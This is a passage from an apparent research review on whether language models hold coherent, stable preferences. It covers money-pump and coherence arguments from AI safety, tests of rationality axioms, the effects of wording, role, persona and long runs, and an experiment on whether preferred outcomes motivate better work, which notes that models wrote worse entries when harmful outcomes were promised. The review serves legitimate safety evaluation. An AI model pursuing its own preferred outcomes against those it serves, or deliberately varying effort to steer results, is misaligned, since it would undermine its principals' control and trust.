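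This could reflect impartiality, or the model could be following an arithmetic rule. An agent with a weight and a curvature of exactly 0.5 maximises √x + √y, where x and y are the quantities of the two goods. It does this by dividing its points in proportion to how many units a point buys of each good, and the original prompt stated those two numbers. A model that split its points in the ratio of the numbers in the prompt, whatever the goods were, would satisfy GARP perfectly and produce estimates very close to GPT-3.5's. This rule can't be the whole explanation, because a model following it would also have passed when the researchers reworded the prices. But neither the CCEI nor the fitted function can distinguish such a model from one that cares equally about itself and a stranger.

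### Choices between gambles

Satisfying GARP shows that some utility function fits an agent's purchases, but not that the agent maximises expected utility. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the four conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering met these conditions more often than models that answered at once. Models that answered at once often failed basic requirements, and the researchers call their use in economic or game-theoretic settings "fundamentally ungrounded".

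The result for completeness depends on how researchers measure it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines a completeness index as the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on offer. A model that can't compare two outcomes but always writes "A" would score a perfect 1. Tak and colleagues' sample prompts also allow "Indifferent", which helps, but they include no answer for being unable to compare the options. One version of Qwen3, asked to choose between $20 and $30, reasoned that it couldn't receive money and that "Indifferent" was probably correct, but then answered $30.

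The researchers also tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on risk with reasoning switched on. Offered a gamble or a sure amount, it almost always chose whichever paid more on average. It treated a stated probability of 10% as 10%, whereas people tend to overweight small chances. But when the average payouts were equal, it strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance. An agent might do this because it believes the unknown odds are worse than even, or because it dislikes not knowing them. Only the first reason is consistent with expected-utility theory. A test by Echenique and Kota Saito checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can together explain an agent's investments across possible events. Andrews found no study that had applied this test, or a similar one, to language models.

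Tak and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to act as if it felt a particular emotion. Even mild fear stopped it gambling almost entirely, however good the odds, while anger made it accept gambles worth less on average than the sure amount. Its compliance with the four axioms fell only modestly, so an evaluator who tracked only that score would have missed how much its attitude to risk had changed.

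## Whether a capable agent must have one complete ordering

The tests described so far measure how closely existing models fit a utility function. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, more capable agents will fit one almost perfectly, because others could exploit any agent that didn't. Thornley (2023) sets out this argument in *There are no coherence theorems*. The argument is that an agent that doesn't behave like an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Sufficiently advanced agents will avoid dominated strategies, so they will behave like expected-utility maximisers. If this is right, an evaluator can assume without testing that a highly capable agent has a complete ranking.

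People who make this argument often cite "coherence theorems" for its opening step, but Thornley checked those theorems and found that none of them establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about exploitation. Dutch book arguments do concern exploitation, since they show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The support for the opening step comes instead from money-pump arguments, which describe series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leave it worse off than it began. Unlike theorems, these arguments depend on debatable assumptions about how the agent chooses.

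### Cyclic preferences

Recall the traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff. If the traveller has a ticket to Cardiff, a trader can make three offers:

1. The trader offers an Amsterdam ticket for the Cardiff ticket. The traveller prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff and accepts.
2. The trader offers a Bangkok ticket for the Amsterdam ticket. The traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam and accepts.
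3. The trader offers the Cardiff ticket for the Bangkok ticket and $10. The traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, even at that price, and accepts.

The traveller now has the original ticket and $10 less, and the trader can start again. This is the standard pump that Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes. The payment need not be money, as long as the traveller ends up with something just like the original but worse in one respect they care about. (The money pump index applies the same idea to shopping data.)

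*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the traveller falls for this only if they treat each trade as the last. A traveller who knows about all three offers can reason backwards from the third. They would accept it, so the second trade leads to Cardiff minus $10, which they like less than Amsterdam, and they refuse it. The first trade is then just a swap of Cardiff for Amsterdam, which they accept, and they stop there without losing anything.

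But looking ahead doesn't protect the traveller from every pump. Suppose they can pay $10 now to settle on Cardiff, or wait. If they wait, they can take Bangkok for free or wait again to choose between Amsterdam and Cardiff, also for free. At the last stage they would choose Amsterdam, so at the middle stage they would take Bangkok, which they prefer to Amsterdam. At the start, they therefore expect waiting to lead to Bangkok. They prefer Cardiff to Bangkok even after paying $10, so they pay, although they could have had Cardiff for nothing by waiting twice.

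Older money pumps against agents with foresight depended on the doubtful assumption that an agent would still trust its own rationality at points it could reach only by acting irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this assumption with a pump in which every move an agent would choose by reasoning backward ends the process, as in the example above.

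The case against cyclic preferences is therefore strong, at least for agents that meet people willing to exploit them. Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who found that a trader could build money pumps directly from language models' intransitive preferences.

An agent can avoid cycles and still lack a utility function. It might prefer A to B and B to C but have no preference between A and C. Its preferences then contain no cycle but aren't transitive. Thornley traces the argument from exploitation to a 2007 paper in which Stephen Omohundro overlooks completeness and so treats the absence of cycles as transitivity.

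### Incomplete preferences

Suppose an agent owns a Fabergé egg (A). It prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar (A−), but it can't rank a long-lost wedding album (B) against either. A trader offers the album for the egg. The agent doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so it may accept. The trader then offers the egg back for the album and a dollar. The agent doesn't prefer the album to A−, so it may accept again, and it ends up with A− when it could have kept A. Thornley credits this money pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang.

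This money pump is weaker than the one against cyclic preferences because it shows only what may happen. The traveller with cyclic preferences can escape only by turning down something they prefer, but the egg's owner can refuse either trade without acting against any preference.

The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes optimal from maximal options, which helps to explain how such an agent can choose. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option on offer, and maximal if no other option is better. When the ranking is complete, every maximal option is also optimal. For our agent, the egg and the album are both maximal, but neither is optimal. Sen illustrates this with Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks because it can't rank them. Eating from either haystack would have been maximal, and starving was clearly worse than both.

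An agent can choose sensibly without a complete ranking by always picking a maximal option. The money pump works because an option can be maximal on a short menu but not on a longer one. A− is maximal when the only alternative is the album, but not when the egg is also available. An agent that considers each menu separately can therefore end up with something it would never have picked from the full list.

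A single utility function can't represent these preferences, but a set of functions can. The agent weakly prefers x to y if every function in the set gives x at least as high a number as y. Two functions are enough here:

| | Egg (A) | Egg minus $1 (A−) | Album (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second function | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Both functions put A above A−, but they differ on where the album ranks. The agent prefers one option to another only when both functions rank the first higher. If the number of outcomes is finite, every transitive ranking, even an incomplete one, has a set of functions that represents it in this way. An evaluator who used such a set could predict that the agent will pick a maximal option, but often not which one.

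### Refusing what is worse than a past offer

Thornley argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this policy and has traded the egg for the album will refuse A−. It keeps the album, which it doesn't rank below A−, so the policy doesn't leave it worse off by its own standards.

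Thornley also shows that the policy never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can reason backwards. Suppose the agent turns down A and later has to choose between X and Y, and that it prefers X to Y. If X is worse than A, the policy rules out X and leaves Y. But by transitivity, Y must also be worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that both options were worse than A, so it would not have turned A down.

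Agents often don't know what trades are coming. If the album burns after the swap and the agent can then choose only between the egg minus a dollar and the egg minus two dollars, the policy forbids both, although the agent should obviously take the first. Thornley blames such losses on missing information rather than on the agent's preferences. This is fair, since bad luck can also hurt an agent with a complete ranking, but a workable policy would still need an exception for such cases.

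The policy also requires memory, and a language-model agent may have no record of what it turned down in an earlier session. It could give up the egg in one session and accept A− in the next, with each choice following the policy given the information it had. An agent that ranked the album above A− would refuse the second trade even without a record.

Gustafsson goes further and uses money pumps to defend every axiom of expected-utility theory, including completeness, as a requirement of rationality. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still bring about. An agent choosing between the album and A− has the same two options whether or not it once owned the egg. If it can rationally choose A− in one case, it can in the other, so a series of rationally permissible choices can cost it a dollar. Refusing A− because it used to own the egg seems similar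 to refusing to sell a share for less than one paid for it.

Gustafsson's argument is a serious one about rationality, but the AI safety argument depends on a prediction about how agents will behave. An agent that takes its past choices into account may violate Gustafsson's assumption, but this trader still can't make money from it. Pressure to avoid exploitation would therefore give the agent no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. On this evidence, I would not expect capability alone to remove those gaps.

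Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If the argument for completeness fails, those pumps don't show that an agent with incomplete preferences must satisfy the other axioms either.

Another reason for an agent to settle its comparisons is that gaps can make it miss out on gains. For example, an agent with two utility functions might receive one of two offers, each with probability one half. One offer adds 3 to the first function and subtracts 1 from the second, and the other does the reverse. If the agent trades only when a trade is better by both functions, it refuses either offer and gains nothing. If it had planned to accept whichever offer came, each function would have had an expected gain of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1.

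Planning ahead makes such an agent look more like a utility maximiser. Suppose it chooses a plan, and no other plan or random mixture of plans is at least as good on every function and better on at least one. The chosen plan then maximises some weighted sum of the functions. A single utility function can therefore explain what a careful agent does in any one sequence of choices that it knows about in advance. But the agent's preferences don't determine the weights, and its plan for the next sequence may correspond to different ones. An evaluator who fitted a utility function to the first sequence could then mispredict the agent's choices in the second.

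### What counts as an outcome

These arguments assume that the agent cares about what it ends up with and not about the trading itself. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out that, without such a restriction, any behaviour maximises some utility function. If outcomes are entire histories of the world, we can assign 1 to every history in which the agent does what it actually does and 0 to all the others. A robot that only twitches maximises such a function. So does the traveller who pays $10 to get back to Cardiff, because the function assigns 1 to the history with three trades and 0 to the history in which they kept their ticket.

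The claim that capable agents will maximise utility is a prediction only if researchers decide in advance what the utility function can depend on. If it can depend only on the traveller's destination and remaining money, a utility maximiser that values money won't pay to return to where it started. For an AI agent, the resource might be money or computing time, and the prediction rules out some behaviour if the agent needs that resource for its goals and has no preference about how it is spent. Mazeika and colleagues' fixed list of 500 outcomes is also a restriction, and it allows a cycle of preferences among those outcomes to count as a failure.

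How outcomes are defined also determines whether an agent following Thornley's policy is a utility maximiser. Suppose it chooses A− over the album (B) in a fresh session, but in another session gives up A for the album and then refuses A−. A utility function over the three items would need u(A−) ≥ u(B) for the first choice, u(B) ≥ u(A) for the second, and u(A) > u(A−) because the agent prefers A to A−. These can't all be true. A function could fit if "A− after giving up A" counted as a separate outcome, but redescribing outcomes to make choices consistent makes new choices harder to predict.

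### Why forced choices hide gaps

Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preference gap by making one option slightly better. An evaluator could do the same by raising the $3,000 offered against the car to $3,100. An agent that can't rank the egg against the album may still be unable to rank them when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

A single forced choice can't distinguish indifference from a gap in the agent's ordering. Adding a dollar to one option and asking again gives better evidence, but a noisy complete ranking can produce the same answers as a gap. In a Thurstonian model, suppose an egg and an album both have a mean utility of 0, and the egg with a dollar has a mean of 0.3. Suppose also that the variance is 0.01 for both versions of the egg and 4 for the album. The model then predicts that the agent will choose the egg with the dollar over the plain egg about 98% of the time,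 but over the album only about 56% of the time. An evaluator would conclude that the album's utility varies a lot, when the agent may be unable to compare it with the egg.

The obvious remedy is to allow a third answer. In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues tried this by asking people 15 questions about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions gave each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin, while another of 60 had to pick a patient.

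The first group chose the coin in 275 of its 930 answers (about 30%). The second group gave 149 of its 900 votes (17%) to the less popular patient in each pair. That share would have been about 23% if the people who would have flipped a coin had picked at random, and about 11% if they had split the same way as the people who did choose. The researchers rejected both assumptions. An evaluator therefore can't safely treat a forced answer from an undecided person as either a random pick or an ordinary preference.

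Someone who chooses to flip a coin between two options may not have a preference gap. McElfresh and colleagues describe people who are undecided because the options seem too similar, because both are attractive, or because neither is good enough. Others may not want responsibility for the decision. The reason closest to a preference gap is a conflict between attributes, such as when one patient is younger but the other drinks less.

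Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave 14 of these scenarios to nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran the full set 60 times for each model, keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. When they added "Flip a coin" as an option, the models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so more often than the others, but much less often than people. Replacing the coin with answers such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

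When the researchers described Patient B first, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in 36% of the scenarios. Its preference changed only where the patients had different numbers of dependents. GPT-4o's preference changed in 7% of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in none. The study shows why decisive answers are weak evidence of a complete ranking, although these models have all been superseded and the rates may not apply to current ones.

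In a separate experiment, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro compared eight patient profiles. With no earlier answers in the conversation, they consistently ranked the best and worst profiles. But when choosing between a young patient who drank often and an equally healthy old patient who rarely drank, both models chose whoever was labelled Patient A. This could be a preference gap, or indifference combined with a position bias. Either way, the models gave a definite answer without a stable preference between the patients.

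Training can make a model choose to flip a coin without teaching it when to do so. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 decisions made by 132 people. None of the models had chosen the coin flip before training. Afterwards they chose it often, but more than 60% of those choices were in cases where the person had picked a patient. The models also did not flip a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

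An evaluator can look for gaps without relying on the model to report them, by having it choose between B and A− both in a fresh session and after it has given up A for B. If the model reliably prefers A to A−, and reliably chooses A− in the fresh session but B after giving up A, then no single ranking of the three options explains its choices.

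## Whether preferences survive changes of wording, degree and role

A fitted ranking predicts untested choices only if it stays the same when the question changes. To check whether models' preferences survive such changes, several research groups have made outcomes slightly better or worse, reworded questions or given models a new role.

### Making an outcome better or worse

If a model prefers a decent generator to a bicycle, it should also prefer an excellent generator to the bicycle. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models follow this principle. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, for seven in total. The versions differ in quality, not number, so they might range from a poor generator to an excellent one, but not from one generator to five.

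A badly written ladder could make a sensible model look incoherent, so the researchers had GPT-5.5 check all 146 ladders and kept 100. A ladder passed only if GPT-5.5 chose the better version in at least 95% of direct comparisons within it and put its seven versions in the right order when they were shuffled. The researchers also dropped ladders whose steps clearly changed something besides the intended quality.

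They then compared every version with the same 30 outcomes from outside its ladder, using 20 forced choices for each pair (ten in each order). For one ladder and one comparison outcome, this produces seven win rates, from p₁ for the worst version to p₇ for the best. A coherent model's win rates should never fall as the outcome improves:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

A curve that rises through 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes. If the fifth win rate were 48% instead of 65%, the curve would fail, because the model would choose the fifth version less often than the fourth. Each model produces 3,000 curves, and its score is the share that pass. The models that the researchers tested both with and without written reasoning before the answer scored as follows:

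| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The GPT-5.4 models did much better with reasoning. Nano, the smallest, scored higher with reasoning than the standard model did without it. But GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with reasoning, so reasoning doesn't reliably help.

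The scores also don't rise with model size, unlike those Mazeika and colleagues found with their measures. Mini scored higher than the standard GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0%, slightly above the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that such training might even make the smaller model more coherent.

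One objection is that the test fails models for small dips. A model that chooses one version in 90% of answers and the next in 85% fails, even though it favours the same side both times. Chance could produce many such dips. If the passing curve above gave a model's true probabilities, and each answer were an independent draw, the model would pass less than half the time. The researchers set the models to pick the most probable token each time, which should remove much of this noise but probably not all.

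Ajayi and colleagues call the test "deliberately unforgiving" and answer the objection with further measures. On average, the best-fitting curve that moves in only one direction accounts for 93% of the variation in the win rates, and 77% of the curves have a statistically reliable upward trend. A version's place on the ladder also helps predict held-out choices for about 95% of ladders. The researchers conclude that models respond to improvements but don't rank the versions in a consistent order. Unclear ladders can't explain this, since the models chose the better version in 97% of direct comparisons within a ladder.

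These measures support the claim that models' preferences are incoherent, but they also limit how much the incoherence matters. An evaluator who predicts that a model will be more likely to choose an outcome as the outcome improves will usually be right about the overall trend but often wrong about a single step.

The test is also too lenient in letting flat curves pass. A model that answered "A" to every question would have a win rate of 0.5 for all seven versions and score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the table, but its curves are unusually flat. With reasoning, only 58% of them trend reliably upward, the lowest share of any model tested. Some of its lead may therefore come from choices that the improvements didn't affect.

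Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning, the models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species and 39% on ladders about personal freedom. The researchers suggest this is because the training text contains more disagreement about freedom. That may be right, but the comparison uses only four ladders about life and species and three about freedom.

### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they fitted depend on the wording of the questions. They varied the questions' language, syntax, framing and option labels, and also placed them in a software-engineering context. They report that the utilities fitted to each version correlate highly, whereas randomly generated utilities do not.

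Two sets of utilities can be highly correlated and still put many pairs of outcomes in opposite orders. If each set follows a bell curve and the correlation is 0.95, this will happen to about one pair in ten. Most of those pairs will be outcomes with similar utilities. So the check supports using the ranking to tell very good outcomes from very bad ones, but it provides much weaker evidence about choices between similar outcomes.

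The answer format, like the wording of the question, can affect the preferences a model expresses. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between options that included writing a poem, designing a water filter, planning the sabotage of nuclear plants and doing nothing. The models answered either in free text, where they could refuse to choose, or in a structured format that forced a choice. The experimenter fitted a rating to each option, with doing nothing fixed at zero. Every task stayed on the same side of zero in both formats and for both models, but the sizes of the ratings sometimes differed a lot.

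Part of the difference arose because both models, when answering in free text, often declined to pick between two tasks they disfavoured, which left little data on how those tasks compare. The free-text format also let the models reason before choosing. The same experiment offered pairs of tasks to be done one after the other. A pair's rating roughly matched the sum of the two tasks' ratings, with some clear exceptions. Haiku 4.5 rated many single tasks above doing nothing but rated sequences of those same tasks below it, so an evaluator could not have predicted its choices by adding up the single-task ratings.

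Moving from a general principle to a particular case is a larger change. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They asked each in ten paraphrases and recorded how often a model endorsed the principle. They then put the model in specific situations and recorded how often its choice fitted the same principle. The absolute difference between the two rates averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1. For individual questions, it ranged from no difference to a complete reversal. They dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from this analysis because it stayed neutral on most of the general questions.

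Some of these differences are not inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one person to save five, and chose to swerve an autonomous car into one pedestrian to save five others. It refused to swerve when that would kill two people. Gu and colleagues count this as a switch from judging by consequences to obeying a prohibition on harming people. However, someone who thinks saving five justifies one death but not two could give all three answers without contradiction. To show the model had changed principles, the researchers would need cases where no single threshold fits its answers.

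In another, more troubling example, GPT-4.1 was told that it was Peter and chose a very attractive partner over one with average looks and a higher income. It chose the higher earner when told that it was Kate, who had the same looks and income as Peter. When the researchers asked why, it cited compatibility and didn't mention that the chooser was now a woman. An evaluator who relied on the explanation would have missed the factor that changed the choice. Both models are now well out of date, so the averages matter less than the method of changing one detail at a time.

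### Asking for an amount

Many agents act for someone else, and a developer may want to know how much that person values each option, not just which one they would choose. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's answers about money agree with each other. The models judged the preferences of a person described in the prompt, not their own. An inconsistency could therefore come from an unstable estimate of that person's preferences, and needn't show that the model's own preferences are unstable.

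Suppose flight X costs $300 and flight Y costs $350. Asked for the most this person would pay, a model says $400 for X and $480 for Y. X is then worth $100 more than its price and Y is worth $130 more, so the person should prefer Y, and its price could rise by $30 before they became indifferent. If the researchers ask directly how much Y's price would have to change to make the person indifferent, the answer should average plus $30. In general it should equal

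[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

where U is the most the person would pay for an item, and p and q are the prices of x and y. This assumes that the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price, which ignores complications such as a tight budget.

The researchers put such questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and asked each question 15 times. The two methods disagreed by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons, depending on the model. Clear reversals, in which one method favoured X and the other Y, were much rarer, at one to six per model. GPT-5.5 gave conflicting amounts in 83% of comparisons but reversed its choice only once. A developer who needed only to pick the better of two offers would therefore rarely have seen the problem.

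Another check compared a direct judgment between two offers with the sum of two smaller steps through a third offer. Disagreement ranged from 6% of comparisons for Qwen 3.6 27B to 69% for Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen's rate may be low because its answers varied so much from one attempt to the next that the tests often could not distinguish a real disagreement from noise. On hotel rooms, its responses fitted a single utility function worse than any other model's, with a typical error of 45% of the price.

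Ford and colleagues didn't put the same questions to people, who also give different prices when the question changes, so their results can't show that models are less consistent than the customers they would represent. Given these results, a developer should still check that the two kinds of answer agree before combining them in one calculation.

### Giving the model a role

A role can change a model's choices even when it contains almost no information. In one task in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), Gemma 4 12B strongly preferred the cheaper of two flights. After the researchers added a sentence that gave no information about the traveller, the model chose each flight about equally often. One of the descriptions they tried was "You are a consumer."

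The model's preference for cheap flights when it had no role may have owed more to incidental wording than its near-even choice when it had one. In the same experiment, the researchers divided the credit for each answer among the words of the prompt. Prices and travel times typically received 26% of the credit given to the words of the task when the model had no role, and as much as 41% when it had one. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model's answers without a role reveal its true preferences and that a role distorts them.

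Roles can change what a model prefers without making it less consistent. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which giving models an occupation changed their preferences substantially but had little effect on their economic rationality. By contrast, Wen's 2025 result, which Andrews cites, was that expert roles made models less likely to satisfy GARP. The two findings may reflect different roles, models or tests. If the first finding holds for a given model, a consistency score won't reveal the change in preferences, because the new preferences are also coherent.

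For AI agents, the most important change of role is from giving advice to acting. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, compares models in both roles. Role affected the values they expressed more than language, theme or sampling randomness did, but the size of the effect varied widely. DeepSeek V3.2 moved by 0.071 on the benchmark's scale between advising and acting, and GigaChat 2 Max by 0.461. Three models were stable on both of the benchmark's dimensions and three shifted a lot on both, while others, including DeepSeek V3.2, were more stable on one than the other. A questionnaire that treats the model as an adviser may therefore predict the behaviour of one company's agent quite well and another's badly.

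Reading a model's instructions can't replace testing its preferences. The preferences that Abels and colleagues fitted differed from those specified in their instructions, and the differences varied between preferences, settings and models, so an evaluator couldn't correct for them with a single adjustment.

### Long runs

Even if an agent's role stays the same, the text it works from grows with every step. In early 2025, researchers tested language models in long simulations where pursuing a good thing without limit was a mistake. In some, the model had to keep one or more quantities near a target, as a body regulates its temperature. In others, it had to use a resource sustainably, or balance several goods, each of which became less valuable as the model acquired more of it. At each step, the model received the current quantities and a reward for its last action. In the simulations with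 a target, the reward fell if a quantity went too high.

The models often did well at first, then began to behave as if they had to maximise one quantity, neglecting the others. Once this started, they usually didn't recover. The change happened well before the context window was full, so a lack of space doesn't explain it. Some runs succeeded to the end, so the models were able to do the task.

The researchers suggest that language models may still be biased towards maximising a single quantity, even though they appear to balance several. They also suspect a simpler cause, that language models tend to continue patterns in their text. If the text already shows a model increasing the same quantity three times, the model is likely to increase it again. Abels and colleagues' repetition bias, a bonus for repeating the last action, would produce similar behaviour without any change in what the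 model values.

An evaluator could separate these explanations by restarting a run from the same state with the record of past actions removed. If the model went back to balancing its goals, the record caused the drift, but if it kept maximising, the drift would need another explanation. In these runs, a utility function fitted to an agent's first steps would have failed to predict its later behaviour, and no short questionnaire could have revealed the drift. Current models are several generations newer and may drift less or not at all.

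### Which unit has the preferences

When evaluators say that "GPT-5.4 prefers x to y", they attribute the preference to the trained model. The evidence on roles and long runs suggests that the preference may instead belong to the persona that the instructions create, or to the individual conversation.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), researchers fitted utilities to the task choices of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, then trained a linear probe to predict those choices from the models' internal activity. The probe identifies a direction in that activity corresponding to preferring a task. The researchers also pushed the activity along this direction while the model was choosing, whereas Mazeika and colleagues tested only whether information about preferences was present.

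Pushing the model along this direction changed the choices of every persona tested, even though the direction was found using only the default persona, the helpful Assistant. The direction also tracked the change in preferences when the model was given an evil persona. Personas therefore seem to share some of the mechanism that turns an evaluation into a choice, while differing in which tasks they rank highly. A utility function describes the ranking, so on this evidence it belongs more to the persona than to the shared mechanism.

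The Assistant persona may still have a special status. A LessWrong post, *what would it mean if assistants are privileged*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues that a model in use has the "quasi-desires" of the Assistant and not those of the human whose words also appear in the text. He argues this partly because developers gave further training only to the Assistant persona. This is a good reason to test the Assistant first, but an evaluator can't infer from it what will happen when a company gives the model another persona, which is common in deployed products.

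The conversation matters because a model's earlier answers become part of its input. Gu and colleagues started a fresh session for each prompt because models otherwise tended to give answers consistent with their earlier ones. A model might therefore keep one ranking throughout a conversation and a different one in the next. An evaluator who asked all the questions in a single session would find stable preferences, but would be wrong to expect the same preferences in the next session.

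Evaluators can test whether the model, the role or the conversation best predicts an agent's choices without deciding what a preference is. They can fit utilities separately for several models, each in several roles and over several conversations, and compare the results. If a model's utilities are similar in every role, evaluators need to know only which model it is to predict its choices. If two models in the same role resemble each other more than either resembles itself in another role, the role predicts choices better than the model does. If utilities differ between conversations with the same model in the same role, evaluators also need to know what has already happened in the conversation to predict the next choice.

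## Whether stated preferences guide what agents do

A model's ranking of outcomes could stay the same through every change of wording and role and still affect only its answers to questions about its preferences. Safety researchers worry about an AI agent's preferences mainly because the agent might work to bring about what it prefers. To test for this, an evaluator has to make a preferred outcome depend on what the agent does in some task other than choosing between outcomes.

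### Offering a preferred outcome for good work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran this test on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities separately for each model and each of four kinds of outcome: saving the lives of people of a given religion, saving the lives of people of a given nationality, saving the lives of animals of a given species, and a political policy. The 28 fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and 88.9% in the worst case. By the usual standard, these models had clear preferences.

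The researchers then had each model write a competition entry: an essay, a grant proposal abstract, an incident report, or a translation from Chinese. The prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the promised outcome, one from the top third of that model's ranking and one from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two entries in both orders without seeing the promises. The researchers used the majority verdict and left out ties.

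If the models' preferences worked as incentives, entries written for high-ranked outcomes should have won clearly more than half the time. Across 8,400 pairs they won 51.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. Zhou and Ackerman also analysed each of the 28 combinations of model and task, and high-ranked outcomes did not reliably produce better writing in any of them.

This null result would mean little on its own. The models might already have been writing as well as they could, the judges might have been unable to tell good work from better work, or the models might have ignored the sentence about the sponsor. The researchers tested these explanations by changing other parts of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first side named:

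| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked | 51.2 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 |
| Appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8 | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5 | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 |

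An appeal for effort was a statement that the competition was important and that the model had to perform well. It reliably improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to do better and the judges could detect the difference. It also affected length, which doesn't depend on the judges' taste. Incident reports became about 66 words longer and essays 17 words longer, while a high-ranked outcome made essays 0.3 words longer.

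Entries written for high-ranked outcomes were well short of the models' best work. They won only 48.6% of comparisons against entries from the ordinary prompt, which the appeals for effort had easily beaten. This counts against the explanation that any promise of a good outcome, high-ranked or low-ranked, already brought out a model's best work.

Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful outcomes, such as research on bioweapons. After the researchers removed refusals, entries written for these outcomes lost more often than they won, so the models didn't ignore the promise.

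The choice of tasks also mattered. The researchers first tried a strong appeal for effort on standard science, mathematics and coding benchmarks, and it didn't raise the scores. A null result for incentives on those benchmarks would therefore have been uninformative.

### What the null result leaves open

The average is precise enough to rule out a large effect, but the results for individual combinations are much less precise. Each combination had at most 300 comparisons, and after the correction for testing 28 combinations, a win rate had to reach about 59% to count as reliable. A modest preference effect in one model on one task could therefore have gone undetected.

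The models may also not have believed the promise. The sponsor was invented, and a person who thought so wouldn't work harder for the prize. The researchers doubt that disbelief explains the result, because promising harmful outcomes in the same competition did change the writing, and suspicion rarely appeared in the models' written reasoning. But a model trained to avoid weapons research might write worse whenever a prompt mentions it, whether or not it expects anyone to fund the research. A more direct check would be to ask the model, in a separate session, how likely the outcome is if its entry wins.

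Even an agent that believes the promise needs a reason to think extra care will help. Suppose one outcome is worth 10 more to an agent than no prize, another is worth 1 more, and extra care would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 12%. Extra care is then worth 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 for the first outcome and 0.02 for the second. If taking that care lowers the agent's utility by 0.3, it won't do so for either outcome. If this explanation is right, a large enough prize should make a difference, but Zhou and Ackerman found no sign of that. Writing quality didn't rise with the gap between the two utilities, and even the promise of saving 1,000 people didn't produce better writing than a prompt with no outcome.

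Preferences may affect writing quality less than most other behaviour, because developers train models to answer well whatever the subject. Preferences might have more influence on what an agent recommends or refuses to do. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most capable models of the time because of the cost.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

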